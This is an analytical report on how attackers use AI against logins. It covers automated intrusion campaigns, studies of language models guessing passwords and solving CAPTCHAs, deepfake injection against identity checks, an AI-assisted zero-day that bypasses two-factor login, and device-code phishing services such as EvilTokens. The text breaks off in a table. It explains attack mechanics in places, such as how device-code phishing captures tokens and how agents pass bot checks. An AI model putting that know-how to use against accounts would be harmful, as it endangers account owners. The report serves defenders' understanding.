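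Accounts of the November attack differ on how much of it was automated. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an intrusion with no human involved at any stage. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, says the attacker automated finding the flaw, writing the exploit and using it to gain access. Her list does not include choosing whom to attack or making use of what was stolen. Google rates the threat at Stage 5 on its own scale, where AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved, according to Mancini (2026) in *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'*. Someone also had to set the system up. Its configuration file includes a comment in Russian on where to enter the keys for the AI services.

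The server also held password-guessing scripts and data taken from victims, apparently mostly French websites in media, entertainment and education. These files show that the operator had attacked real organisations, but not how often exploit_agent succeeded or how many of the victims it broke into without the other scripts.

Google also gave examples of how little time defenders now have. In late August, attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut, which manages office printers, before a fix was available. Within a day of the flaws becoming public, security researchers had used language models to write working exploits, Riley reports. Four days after disclosure, another campaign hit hundreds of organisations, probably with exploits that AI had helped to write. At one organisation, the attacker gained control of the main administrator account within minutes.

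Some of this output is poor. After the makers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. Defenders still have to identify the few that work.

Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. AI may be part of the reason, but who or what found the flaws cannot be determined from these figures. August could also have been an unusual month.

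### Skill, time and scale in the two campaigns

AI services gave the FortiGate attacker some added skill by writing programs and plans that someone of low to medium ability might not have managed alone. But the attacker still could not do the hard parts, such as fixing an exploit that failed. There is less evidence about the six-hour campaign. Its agents could deal with errors, which the FortiGate attacker often could not, but fixing a crashed scan is much easier than getting into a patched server. The attacker in this campaign had also broken into a cloud environment before the agents started, and may well have been more capable to begin with.

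Exploit_agent comes closer to giving attackers a skill they lacked, because working out an exploit from a patch has usually required a specialist. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that AI lowers the cost of such work for smaller criminal groups. Google also considers the barrier to entry low. But the person who first connected several models into a working attack system may have been a skilled programmer. If the software spreads, later users will need less skill than its author did, as happened with earlier hacking tools.

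The clearest change is in how long the attacks took. The FortiGate campaign lasted more than five weeks, but it was a long series of break-ins, so its length cannot be compared directly with that of a single burst of less than six hours. An attack that short can start after a security team goes home and end before anyone returns. In The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, predicts that criminals will "gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to".

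For now, speed makes these attacks easier to detect because, according to Google, agents running without restrictions leave a lot of traces. This helps only organisations that are watching and can react in time. By the end of October, Google had published a separate guide to defending against such attacks, *ARTEX and Friends* (2026). The FortiGate attacker was harder to identify by tools alone, because professional security testers use many of the same free programs. AWS therefore recommends looking for unusual behaviour, such as odd patterns of VPN logins.

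The scale of the campaigns is harder to compare. One firewall's settings file could contain the passwords of hundreds of employees, so 600 firewalls may have yielded more credentials than the six-hour campaign did. Neither company says how many of the stolen credentials the attackers used.

### How far to trust the companies' accounts

Amazon and Google both sell security services. AWS ends its account by recommending four of its own products, and Google announced its November findings in *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), which also promotes its AI Threat Defense service. Hultquist may be right to argue that defenders will have to use AI agents themselves or risk falling behind, but Google sells such agents.

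The companies have a commercial interest in these findings, but that is not enough to dismiss them, because some of what the companies say does little for sales. AWS's main advice is to take management pages off the internet, stop reusing passwords and turn on a second authentication factor, none of which requires an AWS product. In its review of 2025, Mandiant said that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from basic human and systemic failures, and that it did not regard 2025 as the year when AI directly caused breaches.

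The attackers researchers catch may also be unusual. The FortiGate files, Recon and exploit_agent all turned up on servers that their owners had left unprotected. More careful attackers leave less behind, and they may be better at using AI. The same problem affects Anthropic's view that coordination, rather than technical skill, now sets dangerous attackers apart. This view fits both campaigns, but it is based on 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, so the evidence covers only people Anthropic had noticed.

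Neither account shows what the attacker would have achieved without AI, and this is the biggest gap. AWS believes the FortiGate campaign would once have needed a larger and more skilled team. It bases this largely on the amount of software the attacker had, which measures how much code AI wrote, not how many extra firewalls AI helped the attacker break into. Someone without AI could have downloaded existing scripts and tried the same passwords on the same devices. That person might have broken into 60 firewalls or close to 600.

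## Password guessing, puzzles for bots and face checks

The FortiGate attacker got in with commonly reused passwords. AI could add to this danger by guessing passwords better, or by getting past the puzzles and face checks that services use to keep out bots and impostors. Puzzles and face checks rely on tasks that are hard for machines, so they weaken as models improve. Passwords that people make up also become easier to guess, because models can learn to predict what people choose. A better model doesn't help with guessing a long random password, because it can't reduce the number of possibilities.

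### Guessing at a login and guessing offline

Attackers can guess passwords at a live login page, which security researchers call online guessing, or against a stolen file of password hashes, which they call offline guessing. A service can limit the number of attempts only when the guessing is online.

Suppose a password consists of eight random lowercase letters. Each letter has 26 possibilities, so the number of possible passwords is:

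26⁸ = 208,827,064,576, or about 209 billion

An attacker who can test 10 billion guesses a second can try all 209 billion possible passwords in about 21 seconds. At a login page that allows 100 attempts, the same attacker has about a one in two billion chance of guessing the right one.

The speed of 10 billion guesses a second applies only if the service used a fast hash. If a deliberately slow hash cuts the speed to 10,000 a second, the search takes about 242 days, and the salt means the attacker has to repeat it for every account. Extra length helps even more. A search for a password of 15 random lowercase letters would take more than 5,000 years even at 10 billion guesses a second.

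NIST also recommends that services process each password hash again with a secret key and store that key separately from the passwords, ideally in protected hardware. A thief who has the password file but not the key then has no practical way to guess the passwords.

A language model can't help guess a random password, because every guess is equally likely to be right, but most people don't choose random passwords. NIST's *Authenticators and Verifiers*, guidance to an earlier edition, says that a password needs to be considerably longer to survive offline guessing than online guessing with a limit on attempts. It adds that even a longer minimum length would not ensure that people chose hard-to-guess passwords.

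### Language models as password guessers

In *When Intelligence Fails*, Rehman, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether general-purpose language models can guess passwords from personal details. They used software to invent 20,000 user profiles with names, birthdates, hobbies, email addresses and similar information. They gave each profile to three small open models and asked for ten likely passwords.

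The best model, TinyLlama, guessed 1.34% of the passwords. Falcon-RW-1B guessed 0.64% and Flan-T5-Small 0.57%. Five established methods guessed between 17.0% and 31.1% within ten attempts. The most successful uses statistics on how people structure passwords, such as a word followed by digits.

Even the low scores overstate the models' accuracy, because the comparison ignored capital letters and punctuation. When Rehman and colleagues compared hashes, which match only if every character is right, none of the models guessed a single password.

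This is very weak evidence about larger or specially trained models. TinyLlama has about 1.1 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, which is tiny by current standards. None of the three models had been trained to guess passwords. The researchers also limited each answer to between 50 and 80 tokens, or word fragments, which may have cut off some lists before the tenth guess. The profiles were synthetic, so the scores partly depend on how their passwords were created. The paper also gives two different success rates for one of the established methods, 33.07% in the text and 21.9% in the table.

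Models trained on leaked passwords do much better. An early one, PassGAN, learned patterns from a leak instead of following rules written by experts. PassGPT later used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but also learned only from passwords. *PassGPT+* (Anand, Lakshmanan and Yari, 2026) started with GPT-2 itself, already trained on ordinary web text, and trained it further on passwords from RockYou, a leak that reflects password habits in 2009.

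They compared these models with Hashcat, a standard cracking tool that applies hand-written rules to a list of words. The table shows what share of about 2.4 million passwords each method recovered. None of these passwords appeared in the training data.

| Guesses | PassGAN | PassGPT | Hashcat | PassGPT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.092% | 0.085% |
| 1 million | 0.38% | 0.50% | 0.69% | 0.78% |
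| 10 million | 2.04% | 4.25% | 4.65% | 5.66% |
| 100 million | 6.73% | 19.37% | not reported | 22.53% |

PassGPT+ kept 79% of its success rate on passwords from a 2020 leak without further training, so it had learned password patterns that are not specific to one site or year. Training took 30 hours on a consumer graphics card, which many would-be attackers could afford.

However, the table shows the number of guesses but not how long they take. At 10 billion guesses a second, an attacker can test 100 million passwords in a hundredth of a second, and a rule-based tool can generate far more guesses in that time than a language model can. Better guesses help more when the hash is slow to compute or the site allows only a few attempts. The test also covered only passwords of up to ten characters, so it provides little evidence about passwords with the 15 characters that NIST requires when a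 password is used on its own.

The stronger evidence on limited attempts comes from *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models* (Zou, An and Wang, 2025). The researchers trained language models to use personal information and tested their methods on 11 sets of real passwords. Within 100 attempts, the most that NIST allows, the version given personal details guessed the passwords of 12.54% to 31.63% of ordinary users. By comparison, an attacker with 100 attempts has a one in two billion chance of guessing a password of eight random letters.

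Some of this danger existed before language models. Zou and colleagues report that their model beat the best earlier method by 15% to 46%. These must be relative improvements, since 46% is higher than the model's own success rate. The earlier method would therefore have guessed between 9% and 27% of the passwords. The language model improves on that, but the attacker still needs each victim's personal details.

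Services can respond by allowing fewer attempts. NIST wants the list of banned passwords to be long enough to cover the passwords an attacker would probably try before reaching the limit. But a general list can't contain every combination of a user's name and birth year, so a second factor or a randomly generated password is safer.

Attackers often already have a password that leaked from another site. *Targeted Password Guessing Using k-Nearest Neighbors* (Li and Wang, 2026) cites figures of 20% to 59% for users who reuse an existing password unchanged, and 21% to 33% for those who slightly modify an old one. A single attempt with the leaked password may therefore be enough, and it requires no AI.

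### Puzzles that models can solve

Limits on login attempts do not stop a program that spreads its guesses over many accounts, so many sites also use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. In a typical one, the user must click every picture that contains a bus.

In *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), a test of 20 types of puzzle, people solved 93.3%. The best AI agents managed only about 40%, according to *CaptchaMind* (2026). Models in *COGNITION* (2025) averaged 42.3% on a single try. That is already a problem for sites that let users try again. If each attempt has a 40% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in three is:

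1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%

Scores have risen quickly since then. In *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026), special training raised an open model's success rate from 39.3% to 84.2%. Song, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *HLL* that, without such training, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% of puzzles across ten types and 62% of harder versions. These studies used different puzzles, so the figures do not form a single trend. Developers have released stronger models since.

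Attackers can also get past these puzzles without expensive models. In *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) tested free vision models on a laptop without a dedicated graphics card. Their program passed 92.6% of 500 live sessions of Google's reCAPTCHA, the most widely used CAPTCHA service. It often got individual puzzles wrong, but reCAPTCHA kept offering new ones. Half of the successful sessions took 57 seconds or less.

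Sivakorn and Gottlieb conclude that an attacker now needs almost no skill, because a person can instruct an AI assistant in plain language and write no code. I find this less well supported than the 92.6% figure. The assistant did well on stored puzzles, but in live sessions it was often so slow that the session expired. The researchers did not report an overall success rate for it.

Attackers could already pay services to solve the puzzles. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven commercial solving services, which use human workers, software or both. All seven passed the puzzle-based version of reCAPTCHA in every one of 100 trials. Across all the types of check they support, the services charge between $0.10 and $5.00 per 1,000 solutions. Free models therefore save an attacker at most half a cent per puzzle, so AI adds little to what attackers can already buy, although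 it does let them avoid depending on such a service.

### What sites use instead of puzzles

Some sites check both the answer to a puzzle and how the visitor solves it. A program may drag a slider to the right place but move it too smoothly for a human hand. When Song, Su and colleagues added checks of this kind, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 88% to 24% on the same eight types of puzzle. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 45%.

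This advantage did not last long. Four months later, Song, Peng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* that GPT-5.5 passed 80% of such tests when new software coordinated its actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 77% with this software and 42% with an older agent program, which means that much of the improvement came from the software. Both studies used simulated checks, which are simpler than the systems large sites run.

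Ousat and colleagues looked for four major bot-detection services on the landing pages of about 350,000 popular sites and found at least one on 35,786. Two thirds of those sites used reCAPTCHA v3, which shows no puzzle. It observes the browser and the visitor's behaviour in the background and scores the visit from 0 to 1. Each site decides how high a score it requires.

The commercial solving services passed this version only 23% of the time on average, and the best one passed 63% of the time. The score seemed to depend heavily on the account and browser used. Two AI agents failed all 20 attempts with a newly created Google account, but passed nearly every attempt in a browser with an established one. Ousat and colleagues ran these trials on their own test sites, so results elsewhere may differ. They argue that the weakness is hard to avoid, because attackers can also provide any sign of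 trust that ordinary users can easily provide. The obstacle for attackers is then getting a trusted account, and a more intelligent model may not help much with that.

Some sites still show a visual puzzle when the background check is inconclusive. Sivakorn and Gottlieb call this fallback the weakest link because it gives a suspicious visitor a second chance to get in, with a test that software can solve.

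Many people now send AI agents to shop or fill in forms for them, so Google no longer tries only to separate people from programs. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) describes a system that lets sites set different rules for people, bots and agents, and supports standards that agents can use to identify themselves. If an agent's behaviour looks fraudulent, the site can require a person to respond to a QR code. Google calls this challenge "AI-resistant" and says it aims to make automated fraud unprofitable. The announcement gives no figures on how well the QR code works against attackers.

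### Faces and documents on camera

Banks and government services often need to know who someone is, not just that they are human. They may ask an applicant to photograph an identity document and then record her face, so that software or a member of staff can compare the two. This process, called remote identity proofing, usually happens when someone opens an account, but a service may also use it to restore access to one.

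In a presentation attack, an impostor holds a photograph or a screen up to the camera, or wears a mask. In an injection attack, the impostor bypasses the camera and feeds a prepared image or video into the connection between the device and the service. Generative AI makes injection more useful because it can produce a convincing video of another person's face or alter a picture of a document.

In *Identity Proofing and Enrollment*, the volume of NIST's guidelines on verifying applicants' identities, Temoshok and colleagues consider every kind of remote identity proofing vulnerable to these attacks in some way, including live video calls with trained staff. Comparing faces does not prevent injection, because a good forgery shows the right face. Checks for signs of a live person make the attack harder because the forged video has to pass them too, but they do not cover every case.

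This is an expert judgement with no figures for how often such attacks occur or succeed, so it is much weaker evidence than the CAPTCHA measurements. However, NIST took the threat seriously enough to add controls against injection and forged media in the current edition.

Under these rules, a provider must look for signs that the video does not come from a real camera, such as virtual camera software or a program imitating a phone. It must protect the connection and analyse every image and video for traces of manipulation. It must also test its detection software on known forgeries, record how many the software misses, and show the results on request to organisations that rely on its checks. On video calls, staff must make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to move an object in front of her face. This may cause visible errors in a live forgery, but the test works only as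 long as the task is difficult for forgery software.

NIST allows software that inspects photographs of documents to accept up to 10% of fraudulent ones in testing, and requires software that checks for a live face to accept fewer than 7% of presentation attacks. If a system only just met both limits and the errors were independent, about 0.7% of impostors with a forged document and a mask would pass, or one in 143. The real figure could be much higher or lower, and NIST sets no maximum error rate for injected video. Still, one in 143 is far higher than the one in two billion chance of guessing a random password with limited attempts.

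NIST is stricter about faces and fingerprints at an ordinary login. A service may accept them only together with a physical device that the user has, so a convincing fake face is not enough by itself. The service may not use voice comparison. It must impose delays after repeated failures and disable the biometric check after at most 50 consecutive failures, or 100 if the system has adequate protection against fakes.

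Some identity checks don't require judging a video. The provider can confirm the applicant's postal address with an authoritative source and then send a code there. Temoshok and colleagues consider this a reasonable deterrent to large-scale attacks because it slows the attacker down, though relatives can intercept the letter and a fraudster can redirect the post. At the highest of NIST's three assurance levels, the applicant has to appear at a physical site, where a member of staff attends in person or through a kiosk that the provider controls.

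Some identity documents carry digitally signed data, which a service can check with the issuer's public key. If the key is long enough and the software checks the signature correctly, a forger needs the issuer's private key, and a more realistic picture doesn't help. The signature shows that the data is genuine, but not that the person presenting it is the owner. A digital wallet on a phone can help by requiring a PIN or fingerprint before it releases the data. Electronic passports have no such step, so the service still has to compare faces or confirm the owner in some other way.

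## A two-factor bypass found and exploited with AI

On 11 May 2026, Google disclosed that criminals had prepared to exploit a flaw in a popular open-source tool that administrators use to manage computers through a web browser. The tool did not always require a second factor at login, and the criminals had a script that could log in without one. The flaw was a zero-day, so no fix existed yet, and the criminals planned to attack many organisations at once. Google believes they developed the script with AI, and it had not identified a zero-day exploit made this way before.

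Google withheld the names of the tool, the criminals and the AI model (Quartz, 2026), so most outsiders have to rely on Google's description of the flaw and the script. Miami Herald's *Google says hackers used AI to exploit ‘zero-day' flaw* (2026) reports that Google did not think its own Gemini or Anthropic's Claude Mythos was involved, and places the attempt within the previous couple of months.

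### An exception in the login code

Google traces the flaw to a trust assumption that a developer had written into the code. The tool's rules enforced two-factor authentication, but a fixed exception contradicted them.

The script still needed a valid username and password. In effect, the flaw reduced two factors to one, like the backup-code mistake that NIST warns against.

An invented example shows what such a flaw is worth to an attacker. Suppose that criminals have working passwords for 1,000 servers that run the tool, and that 60% of the owners have turned on two-factor authentication:

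without the flaw: 1,000 × (1 − 0.60) = 400 servers

with the flaw: 1,000 servers

The flaw multiplies the number of victims by 2.5. If 95% of the owners had turned on the second factor, the number would rise twentyfold, from 50 to 1,000. The additional victims are all people who had turned on the second factor, as recommended. The flaw would not help criminals who had no passwords.

Passwords are fairly easy to get because many people reuse ones that have leaked. Criminals also steal credentials through other software. In March 2026, the group TeamPCP hid a credential stealer in LiteLLM, which many developers use to connect their programs to AI models. The group then used the stolen cloud keys and access tokens in partnerships with ransomware gangs, according to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026). Google treats this case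 as separate from the zero-day.

Google also describes PROMPTSPY, Android malware that can record the owner's PIN or lock pattern and replay it later to unlock the phone, which means attackers may not need a flaw in the login. The malware sends a description of the screen to Gemini, which returns the positions to tap, so nobody has to operate the phone by hand. Google's John Hultquist told Help Net Security that malware of this kind is mostly experimental so far.

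### Why ordinary tools miss logic flaws

Developers have long used automatic tools to look for flaws. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of random or malformed inputs and watches for crashes. This works well for memory errors, in which a program writes data to the wrong place and often crashes. A static analyser reads the code without running it and looks for known bad patterns. For example, it might find that text typed by an untrusted user reaches a database command unchecked.

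Neither tool has much to detect when a program accepts a login it should have rejected. Google has not published the faulty code, so the example here is invented. Suppose a program requires a code from a phone at every login. A developer then adds an exception for the company's own maintenance software, assuming that nobody else can send a request labelled "maintenance". A stranger who can add that label can log in without a code.

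The bypass does not crash the program, so a fuzzer records an ordinary successful login. A static analyser finds no dangerous command. To detect the flaw, it would need a rule about who may skip the two-factor code, and the developer may never have written that rule down.

A language model can infer the rule from context, because function names, comments and the rest of the login code all suggest that everyone needs a second factor. It can then detect that the exception lets some requests through without one. Google says leading models excel at finding such contradictions because they can, in effect, read the developer's intent. Human reviewers can do this too, but few have time to read every widely used program so closely.

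The model's inference about the developers' intent may be wrong, because developers also write exceptions on purpose. This is less of an obstacle to attackers when the software is open source, because they can run their own copy and test whether the suspected flaw is real.

Google says models still struggle with complex authorisation logic in large companies. Authorisation determines what a user may do after logging in, such as whether a payroll clerk may see the directors' salaries. Models probably struggle with this because the code alone often does not show who should have access. That may depend on job titles, contracts and settings in several other systems. In the administration tool, by contrast, the intended rule was simple and the exception was in the code.

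Some attackers have tried to make models better at finding logic flaws. Google saw them experiment with an add-on for Claude that contains lessons from more than 85,000 real vulnerabilities that the Chinese bug-reporting platform WooYun collected between 2010 and 2016. The examples direct the model towards logic flaws it might not otherwise prioritise. This suggests that models in early 2026 did not reliably look for such flaws without help, though Google does not say how much the add-on improved results.

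Security companies use models in the same way. *An AI Agent Found a Critical OTP Bypass in Production* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how an AI agent from the company Reflectiz got past an insurer's live login during an authorised test by having the one-time code sent to its own inbox. Here too the login software presumably ran as coded, but it sent the proof of identity to the wrong party. The account comes from a company with a product to sell. A single success shows that a flaw of this general kind can survive in a system that real customers use, but not how often the agent fails.

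### Who wrote the script and who found the flaw

The published evidence of AI involvement comes mostly from the script's style. The script contained many explanatory notes like those in programming lessons, detailed help menus and neat, textbook formatting. It also gave the flaw a severity score on CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10. The people who document a flaw normally assign its score after the flaw is known, and Google concluded that a model had made this one up.

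Coding style alone is weak evidence that AI wrote a script. In the FortiGate campaign, Amazon also had the attacker's AI-generated plans. Google has other evidence that AI wrote this script, but Hultquist declined to discuss it, according to traeai's *Google Says Criminal Hackers Used A.I. to Find a Major Software Flaw*, a repost of a New York Times article by Dustin Volz. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, reviewed the findings before publication. He warned that AI-written code "does not announce itself", but called this evidence "the closest thing yet to a fingerprint at the crime scene".

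A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the style of a script can reveal. Suppose that the odds of AI authorship were even before anyone read the script. Suppose also that 60% of AI-written attack scripts have this combination of features, but only 3% of human-written ones do. The probability that AI wrote the script is then:

(0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.03) ≈ 95%

The same features are much weaker evidence of who found the flaw. If a person had discovered it and then asked a model to write the script, the script would have had the same comments and the same invented score. The features may still be slight evidence that AI found the flaw, because someone who uses a model to write code is more likely to have used one to search for flaws too.

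News accounts from May disagree on whether AI discovered the vulnerability. O'Brien (2026), in *‘It’s here’*, writes that Google found evidence that the hackers had used a language model to discover it. According to CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it*, Google was fairly confident that the group had used AI in a meaningful way throughout, but had not yet determined whether AI had discovered the flaw. In its own report, Google says it has high confidence that a model helped "support the discovery and weaponization" of the flaw. That wording is also consistent with a person suspecting a weakness and using a model to confirm it.

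The type of flaw is some separate evidence that AI found it, since models are good at finding contradictions between rules and exceptions. Google's AI agent, Big Sleep, had found a zero-day in late 2024, so the general ability was not new. But people found logic flaws long before language models existed, and Hultquist told CyberScoop that this group had a "strong record of high-profile incidents and mass exploitation", so its members may well have been able to find the flaw themselves. AI very likely wrote at least much of the script, and it is plausible but less certain that it found the flaw.

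The case is also limited evidence about beginners, because the group's members were experienced criminals and AI may have saved them time or money without giving them an ability they lacked. Volz notes that zero-days were once rare enough to sell for millions of dollars, which put them out of reach of most criminals. If a model can find one for the price of a subscription, cost becomes a much smaller barrier. But a flaw that works only with a valid password is probably worth much less than one that works without it, and Google has not said what the group spent.

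Another case in Google's report shows the savings more clearly. APT45, a hacking group linked to North Korea, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. Google thinks managing the resulting collection of exploits would be impractical without AI.

### How the plan ended

Google reported the flaw to the tool's maker, which issued a patch. O'Brien reports that Google also notified law enforcement, and that it disrupted the operation before any damage occurred. But Google itself says only that its discovery "may have prevented" the use of the exploit.

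One reason for caution is that errors in the attackers' implementation probably interfered with successful use of the exploit, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). The article does not describe the errors, so they could have been in the script, in the way the group set up the attack, or both. If they were in the script, the case resembles the FortiGate campaign, whose attacker could not repair exploits that failed.

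Mistakes like these offer little protection. The flaw was real, and an experienced group could have corrected its script in a few days or hired someone to do so. A coding agent might also have found the error by running the script on a test copy of the tool. The patch was more effective for owners who installed it because it removed the flaw.

Early disclosure is especially damaging to a criminal group that wants to extort money. Hultquist told Help Net Security that criminals often use zero-days in fast, large campaigns. Victims have to learn of an attack before they will pay, so it is hard for extortionists to use a flaw quietly for long. The group therefore needed to reach many victims quickly, before the maker could respond. Government spies usually work more slowly and quietly, so their use of a zero-day can go unnoticed for longer.

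Copies of the tool without the patch remained vulnerable. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of an open-source program to see what changed, and Otto reported that by November Google had found attackers who automated that comparison. By not naming the tool, Google made it a little harder for other criminals to learn which patch to study. But administrators who read about the case could not tell whether they were affected and had to rely on the maker's notices.

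### Authentication flaws in code that models write

Models can also create flaws, because many people now use them to write new software. Hultquist expects the best models to produce "the safest code we've ever built", but says defenders still have to deal with the code that already exists. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, told O'Brien that fixing that code could take years and that the world might be more dangerous in the meantime. Both predictions assume that new code will be better than old code, which depends on how people use the models and whether anyone checks the results.

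In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini to each write three Python scripts that office workers might request. One script collected product prices from websites, one emailed a list of people, and one sorted files into folders. All three chatbots got the same instructions, which described what each script should do but did not ask for security measures. Kahn and Hastings used each chatbot's first answer without correcting it because they assumed an inexperienced user would do the same.

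Kahn and Hastings then had Claude Code review the nine scripts for security problems. It reported 45, which it reduced to 17 types by removing duplicates. Nine types appeared in code from all three chatbots and another five in code from two. They conclude that the risk comes from the kind of task rather than any particular model, and that organisations should ask whether to use such code without review.

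None of the scripts had a login for users, so the study doesn't estimate how often AI-written logins are flawed. The email script did need a password for the mail server. A common mistake is to write such a password directly into the code, where anyone who sees the file can copy it. But the instructions told the chatbots to read the password from a separate settings file, so the study can't show what they would have done without that advice.

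Claude Code also reported "missing / implicit" verification of TLS, the system that encrypts web connections. A program connecting over TLS should check the site's certificate to confirm that it has reached the right site. This is also authentication, but of the site rather than a user. A script that skips the check could send data to an impostor. However, "implicit" suggests that some scripts relied on a default setting. The library that the price-collecting scripts had to use checks certificates by default, so a warning about those scripts could be a false alarm.

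The total of 45 problems is hard to interpret because the instructions told Claude Code to list no more than five per script, and all nine scripts reached that limit. The total therefore doesn't show how many problems there were or whether one chatbot's code had more than another's. The limit may also have encouraged Claude Code to list five problems for every script. Its list includes unused code and a missing time limit on web requests, which are much less serious than a way to take over an account.

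Kahn and Hastings say every script contained exploitable vulnerabilities. But they recorded Claude Code's findings unchanged, and their method did not include attacking the scripts to confirm the problems. They acknowledge that AI review is not the same as expert review, and chose it because inexperienced users would probably check AI-written code with AI. The similarity between the chatbots' results could partly come from using a single model as the reviewer, since it may report the same familiar problems in every script.

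Nine scripts are also very few. Even if every finding was correct, a true rate of 72% would produce nine flawed scripts out of nine about one time in twenty:

0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05

This calculation treats the scripts as independent, but they covered only three tasks, so the real uncertainty is larger. The chatbots suggested the tasks, which may not match what office workers request.

Kahn and Hastings cite a larger study by Tihanyi and colleagues, which found vulnerabilities in more than 62% of C programs written by nine models. Memory errors are common in C, and the percentage does not measure how many of the programs had faulty logins, or had logins at all. Neither figure is evidence that AI-written code is worse than code by people with the same training, because that would require a comparison group working without AI.

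A useful study of logins would ask models to build many complete applications and then try to get into each one without the required proof of identity. Some attempts would have to leave out the second factor or reuse an expired session token, because fuzzers and pattern-matching tools would probably miss an exception like the one in the administration tool. A second model might catch some of these mistakes. Claude Code reported, among other problems in the nine scripts, a check that covered only some of the web addresses it should have, which is close to a logic flaw. But without an expert review for comparison, there is no way to tell how many other flaws it missed.

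## Phishing services that capture logins after the second factor

Phishing services get the account's owner to complete the second factor, then take the session token that the login produces. From February 2026, criminals could rent a service called EvilTokens, which did this through a login method meant for devices such as televisions and printers. Its makers advertised AI features, and several security companies say AI has made such attacks possible for beginners. But renting out finished software does that too, and the published figures don't separate the two effects.

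### A login method for televisions

Device code login avoids the slow process of typing a password with a television remote. The television gets a short code from the service and displays it. The owner enters the code on the service's website using a phone or computer, logs in as usual and approves the request. The service then sends a session token to the television.

In what security companies call device code phishing, an attacker requests a login code and sends it to a user with a plausible reason to enter it, such as a shared document. The user enters the code on the genuine Microsoft site, which has no way to detect how the code reached them, and completes the second factor. Microsoft then sends the token to the attacker's device, because that device requested the code.

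The second factor works as designed throughout. It correctly confirms that the account's owner is logging in, but not that the device waiting for the token is hers. Microsoft explained in April 2026 that because the user approves the request on a separate device, the waiting session isn't strongly tied to her. If she is already logged in, she may only have to enter the code and confirm.

Passkeys don't prevent this either. A passkey's signature is valid only for the genuine site, and that is where the victim logs in. Push Security, which sells browser protection, explains that the attack targets the permission a user grants after logging in, not the login. The security company Huntress recommends passkeys against EvilTokens because they leave attackers no reusable token to steal, but that reasoning is wrong for this attack. The genuine service issues a token after the login, whatever method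 the user chose. Passkeys do defeat the older kits that relay a login through a fake site.

The usual advice to check the web address also fails because the address is correct. Microsoft shows a warning not to enter codes from untrusted sources, but WeLiveSecurity, a site run by the security company ESET, notes that a convincing message can lead people to ignore it.

### What criminals got for $1,500

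EvilTokens cost $1,500 to join plus $500 a month, according to IntelFusions' *Microsoft disrupts AI phishing kit that hit 12,000 inboxes* (2026). The seller also ran a referral scheme. The price included 44 ready-made email themes, and the seller provided video tutorials, so beginners needed less skill.

Microsoft's April account describes a large campaign that matched EvilTokens. The attackers used generative AI to write emails suited to each recipient's job, about subjects such as invoices, requests for bids and manufacturing processes. They used ordinary automation for most other tasks, including searching public profiles and company directories for victims in finance or management. They also used it to start thousands of short-lived servers, which made the attack harder to recognise.

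Automation also gave victims more time to enter the device code, which expires after 15 minutes. In older attacks, the email contained the code, so the attack failed if the recipient opened it too late. In the new campaign, the attacker's web page requested a code only when the victim arrived. Huntress attributes this improvement to AI, but a conventional program can do the same thing. Push Security reports that researchers had already published a tool that delayed the code in a similar way.

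The evidence that AI wrote the messages is partly indirect. Huntress found no two identical lures among 344 affected organisations. CyberScoop's *An AI-powered phishing campaign has compromised hundreds of organizations* reports that this variety led the researchers to suspect AI, but they did not know which tool the attackers had used. Attackers can also vary messages without a language model. Cisco Talos, a security research group, recovered two messages from a related service that were nearly the same except for short random strings, apparently added to get past filters that look for exact matches. The tailoring of messages to people's jobs is better evidence. The Norwegian security company mnemonic also concluded in *EvilTokens* that the service used language models to write messages.

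Citing research by the security company Sekoia, Cisco Talos describes a system that also used AI after the login. One set of models estimated how much money a stolen mailbox might be worth, and another translated emails. The system then produced three fraud plans for each mailbox. Jamie Levy of Huntress says that imitating a victim's writing style used to take a person hours and now takes minutes.

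This work makes each stolen login more valuable, though it doesn't help anyone get past a login. Hughes and colleagues had identified cashing out as one of the main limits on how many victims a criminal can handle. A tool that finds unpaid invoices and drafts the fraudulent email eases that limit, so AI could lead to more attacks on logins without improving the attacks themselves.

On 22 September, Microsoft announced in *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) that it and its partners had disrupted the service. Heaton (2026) reports in *A real Microsoft page, a real code, and a stranger* that they seized 50 websites and more than 150 supporting domains, and that London's Metropolitan Police arrested two men and released them on bail.

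Criminals can also turn to BlueKit and Kali365, which Huntress describes as comparable in infrastructure and sophistication. *Meet Kali365* (Amir, 2026) describes a service rented in tiers whose users employ AI to get around two-factor authentication. However, Kali365 uses the same device code method, which gets past the second factor with or without AI. Push Security adds that Kali365 also offers the older relay method.

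### How much the attacks grew

Two often-quoted figures for the growth in device code phishing, 1,380% and 37.5 times, come from different companies that counted different things.

| Figure | Measured by | What it counts | Period or baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
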